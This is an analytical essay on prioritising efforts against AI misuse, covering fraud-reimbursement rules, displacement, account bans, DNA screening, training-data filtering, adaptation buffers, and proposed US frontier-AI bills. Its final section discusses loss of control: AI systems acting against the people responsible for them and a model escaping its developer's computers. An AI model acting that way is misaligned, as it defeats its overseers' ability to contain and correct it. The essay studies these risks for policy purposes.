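Britain has given its banks a financial reason to prevent fraud. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Victims have recovered nearly 90% of the money lost in eligible cases. American credit card law works similarly. Anderljung and Hazell note that cardholders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which encourages card companies to invest in security.

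Reimbursement alone doesn't reduce crime, because the fraudster still has the money. Crime falls only if banks respond by blocking more payments. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that cases of this kind of fraud fell 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but losses rose 12%. We can't tell from those totals what would have happened without the rule. Fraudsters can also avoid the rule by asking for payments abroad, which it doesn't cover.

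Singapore's response to text-message scams shows how hard it is to judge a measure by its effect on its immediate target. In March 2022 the government set up a registry of organisations allowed to send texts under their own names, so that fraudsters could not pose as a bank. Text-message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Part of the fall was probably a return to normal, because the 2021 quarter included an unusually large wave of texts impersonating one bank. Total scam cases then rose by 47% in 2023, as fraudsters made heavy use of social media and messaging apps.

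Economists and criminologists call this kind of switching displacement. If a measure stops an amount of harm *G* at its target, and a fraction *d* of that harm moves elsewhere, the harm it really prevents is

*G* × (1 − *d*)

Displacement is often far from complete. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and benefits that spread beyond the target in 27%. Most of those measures protected physical places, and a fraudster can switch from texts to a messaging app without travelling, so *d* is probably higher online. Displacement is a stronger objection to protecting one channel than to checking payments, because most frauds need a payment whichever channel they start in.

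When AI companies report on account bans, they mostly publish counts of their own actions. OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks of abusive accounts by October 2025, but there is no good estimate of how much harm this prevented. That depends on what the offenders used next. The discussion of network intrusion used invented uplifts of 0.5 for an unrestricted closed model and 0.3 for the best open-weight one. With those numbers, a ban would remove two-fifths of the uplift for an intruder who switched to the open-weight model. Once somebody published an open-weight model as good as the closed one, a ban would remove none. Complaints on criminal forums suggest that safeguards and bans slow offenders down, but nobody has estimated the financial losses or the number of victims this delay prevents.

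DNA screening, in which suppliers check orders and customers, has a different weakness. In a test published in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. A skilled buyer could therefore get past the screening then in use, but the test didn't measure how many less skilled people the checks would stop or deter, and suppliers can improve their checks. Displacement matters here too, because a refused buyer can try a supplier that doesn't screen. A law that covers every supplier should therefore achieve much more than the same checks done only by suppliers who volunteer.

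The evidence gives only rough support for work against the misuse of deployed models for fraud. Operation Level Up and the frozen transfers probably prevented hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. The case for account bans and DNA screening rests mainly on reasoning about what offenders need.

### Work before release also reduces later harm

Safety work on frontier models can do little about models already on people's computers. But a model that is unreleased today may be causing ordinary, widespread harm in three years. A forecast made then would attribute that harm to existing capabilities, even though work before release could have prevented some of it.

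Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the clearest example. Its misuse now counts as diffusion, but its developers could have removed explicit images from the training data before release, as Stability AI did for version 2. After release, charities and police had to find and remove the images people generated with it one by one.

Safeguards on a closed model can limit misuse for as long as the company offers the model, but the company has to keep repairing them as users find ways around them. The safety of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on choices made before release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from one website, according to Casper and colleagues, and OpenAI cannot monitor or recall those copies.

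One such choice is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, but also removed many harmless documents. Studies suggest that filtering works best when developers leave out a whole field of science, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons. It works poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language, and one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. Hacking knowledge may be especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders both need it, as Moonshot's limited success with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. Enough further training can defeat any of these protections, so the realistic aim is to make that training expensive.

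Tests of unreleased models also help people who do deployment-side work. The tests of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months' warning before the open-weight GLM-5.3 was released. They would have had less time to prepare if nobody had tested the closed model or the company had kept the results secret.

The premise that frontier-side work does little therefore holds for this year's harm from existing models, but much less so for harm a few years from now. Since AI could take two to ten years to spread through most business email fraud, a planner who looks only one year ahead will undervalue work done before release.

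### Nonproliferation, resilience and adaptation buffers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors". They want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. They want AI companies to protect their weights from terrorists and insiders, build safeguards, and check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous abilities. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology.

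Their argument depends on attackers having the advantage. A new pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a vaccine. Operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years or even decades, because they can't interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. A new tool for finding flaws then helps attackers much more than it helps these operators. The authors support wide access to technologies that favour defence, but not to catastrophic ones that favour attack.

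Toner objects that such controls weaken as a given ability gets cheaper to reproduce. Export controls might limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop somebody from putting eight in a basement. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-3 as an example of how quickly access widens. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3.

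Toner, like Hendrycks and colleagues, supports delaying access to dangerous models. They mainly disagree about how long a delay is achievable and how much surveillance and control it would justify. Toner criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for wanting to stop the spread of these models indefinitely, but they also call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

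Toner proposes instead to treat that delay as an adaptation buffer and use it to prepare. Governments could train infrastructure operators, expand disease monitoring and build up vaccine production, while software companies use the best models to strengthen their products before attackers get similar ones. The buffer gets longer if companies delay open releases or researchers predict dangerous abilities earlier. After reading OpenAI's safety tests of its Deep Research tool, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

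Preparation succeeds in time if

*f* + *ℓ* + *r* ≥ *T*

where *f* is the warning before a closed model gains the ability, *ℓ* is the lag until an open-weight model has it, *r* is the further delay before attackers use it, and *T* is the time defenders need. Suppose a hospital group needs 24 months to replace its old systems and the lag is 6 months. If the fastest attackers start immediately, defenders need 18 months' warning before even the closed model exists. A buffer of a few months is enough to patch a browser but not to rebuild a power grid, as Toner partly acknowledges in warning that the necessary changes may prove too slow.

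Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in favour of resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes it the main approach to catastrophic risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most. To enforce it for longer, governments would need powers to license models and restrict open research. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the system, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in other defences.

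Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of computer security as evidence. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted the same tools and often got more out of them because they had better access to their own systems. This history is good evidence about large software companies but weaker evidence about schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan agree are poorly defended. They also accept that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could take major websites offline.

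The evidence on criminals fits poorly with one step in Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of adopting AI in an organisation. Forum members took about three years to make coding assistants common, and AI spread slowly in business email fraud. This slowness gives defenders extra time against ordinary crime, which strengthens the case for resilience. It helps little against a catastrophe, because one fast attacker may be enough to cause one.

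They also explain why governments underinvest in resilience. Building resilience takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. If they are right, governments may put effort into measures aimed at the frontier because those are easier to order, even where they prevent less harm.

In Bernardi and colleagues' account, an AI ability causes wider damage only if it is developed, users can access it, somebody uses it harmfully, and that use succeeds. "Capability-modifying" measures act on the development of the ability and access to it. Adaptation acts later, by discouraging harmful use, defending against it or limiting the damage. Against a tailored phishing email, for example, a company could hide its staff's contact details, train them to recognise the email, and plant false documents among its files so that a thief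 can't trust what they steal.

This division differs from the one between frontier-side and deployment-side work. Account monitoring takes place after release, but Bernardi and colleagues would class it as capability-modifying because it changes who can use the model. It therefore fails against open-weight models, while a bank's payment checks work whichever model the fraudster used. Under a catch-up freeze, money spent on account monitoring would lose value within months, unlike money spent on payment checks.

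They compare adaptation to AI with adaptation in climate policy, which receives an estimated 27% of total spending. That share describes how governments and companies divide their money and isn't a suitable target for AI.

### When restricting a capability makes sense

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to decide between restricting a model and dealing with the consequences. They consider restrictions more justified when other measures are insufficient, the possible harm is large, and the restriction affects few legitimate users. They combine the considerations about harm and legitimate use in a ratio:

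(total harm from misuse / total value of legitimate use) × (targetedness)

Targetedness is how much more often the restriction catches misuse than legitimate use, adjusted for how strongly it affects each. If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefits lost.

Anderljung and Hazell report that an early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text correctly flagged 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. Suppose a misuse filter flagged harmful and legitimate requests at these same rates. If it affected each flagged request equally, its targetedness would be 26/9, or about 2.9, and it would be worth using only if the total harm from misuse were more than about a third of the total value of legitimate use. A filter that flagged 80% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use would be worth using if the harm were more than an eightieth of that value.

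Restricting phishing does badly on this test because a request for a fraudulent email can look exactly like a request for a marketing email. Anderljung and Hazell still support logging suspicious requests so that companies can investigate people who make many of them. Restricting help with known pathogens does much better, since few people have a legitimate need for that help and companies can verify those who do. The framework therefore favours mainly deployment-side work for email fraud, and both safeguards and DNA screening for biological weapons.

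### Why the largest harm need not come first

A large share of harm doesn't by itself justify a large share of the effort. What matters is how much harm the next unit of effort would avert. In this invented example, a funder has enough money for one more team:

| | Fraud with existing models | Harm from new models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of the harm the team can reach | 2% | 30% |
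| Share of that harm it stops | 20% | 10% |
| Share that moves elsewhere | 50% | 0% |
| Harm averted | $18 million | $30 million |

Existing models cause 90% of the harm, but the funder should pay for the frontier team. That choice depends on how much of the fraud would move elsewhere. If only a tenth did, the fraud team would avert about $32 million in harm, slightly more than the frontier team would.

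The same reasoning applies to a whole budget. Usually the first people to work on a problem find the easiest improvements, so each further dollar achieves less. Suppose that spending *x* on a problem reduces its yearly harm from *H* to *H*e^(−*x*/*c*), where *c* is the amount that removes about 63% of the harm. If *c* is the same for both kinds of work, the best division makes the last dollar equally useful in each:

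*x*₁ − *x*₂ = *c* × ln(*H*₁/*H*₂)

Here *x*₁ is spending on existing models and *x*₂ is spending on new ones. With harms of $9 billion from existing models and $1 billion from new ones, existing models should get 2.2*c* more than new ones. With a budget of 10*c*, existing models should get 61% and new ones 39%. With a budget of 4*c*, existing models should get 77%, and with any budget below 2.2*c*, they should get everything. Splitting the money 90 to 10, in proportion to harm, would be wrong in all three cases.

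These numbers also rest on the assumption that a planner can move effort freely. In practice, a bank's fraud investigators can't filter biology out of training data, and the bank wouldn't pay them to do it. British banks now have a strong reason to spend their own money on preventing fraud, so public or charitable money may achieve more where those who could prevent harm don't bear the losses if they fail to act. That could favour a hospital's computer security over another fraud filter at a bank, even though both are deployment-side work. It could also favour independent tests of unreleased models, if AI companies have too little reason to look for problems in their own products.

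### What the American bills would require

American lawmakers have concentrated on safety work at the frontier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

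*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold for catastrophic risk far above the losses in a typical fraud case. Its July text defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The average loss in an AI-tagged complaint to the FBI in 2025 was about $40,000.

The bill also defined a frontier model by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models if developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing power.

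An earlier draft of the July bill included more work on deployed models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes provisions in that draft to help companies share information about cyber threats and to support people who maintain critical open-source software. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, says the bill kept only the core provisions on transparency, audits, incident reports, emergency powers and state law. The incident reports could still help people who work on deployed models if the reports include misuse and the government shares what it learns.

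Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would apply to models after release. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026. According to Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. A developer could do this for a model on its own servers, but not for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

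The emphasis on the frontier may be reasonable, because Congress can address existing misuse in other laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. But the three frontier bills probably won't do much to reduce fraud or image abuse from today's models. Timing is also a problem for the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months.

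### Loss of control is a separate reason

A forecast of misuse harm doesn't estimate the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against the people responsible for them. Even if existing models caused 99% of all misuse harm, the next model could be the first that its developers can't contain. Toner explicitly limits the case for adaptation buffers to misuse, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

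Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways in which people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies could come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do too much damage. Automated AI research could move faster than its safeguards. In both cases the danger could arise without any user intending harm, so fraud statistics and studies of criminal forums cannot be used to estimate its size. Misuse and loss of control overlap when somebody deliberately releases a dangerous AI agent, which would be misuse even if that person later lost control of the agent.

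Frontier work can also be worth more than its effect on misuse, since the same tests and security can serve more than one purpose. A company that tests a model's hacking ability learns how much the model could help a criminal and how easily it might escape from the company's own computers. A planner who weighs the full cost of that test against misuse prevention alone will undervalue it.

Some frontier measures have little to do with misuse. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Its liability rules, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, cover unintended actions that models take against third parties. A forecast of little misuse from new models would not be a good argument against these provisions.
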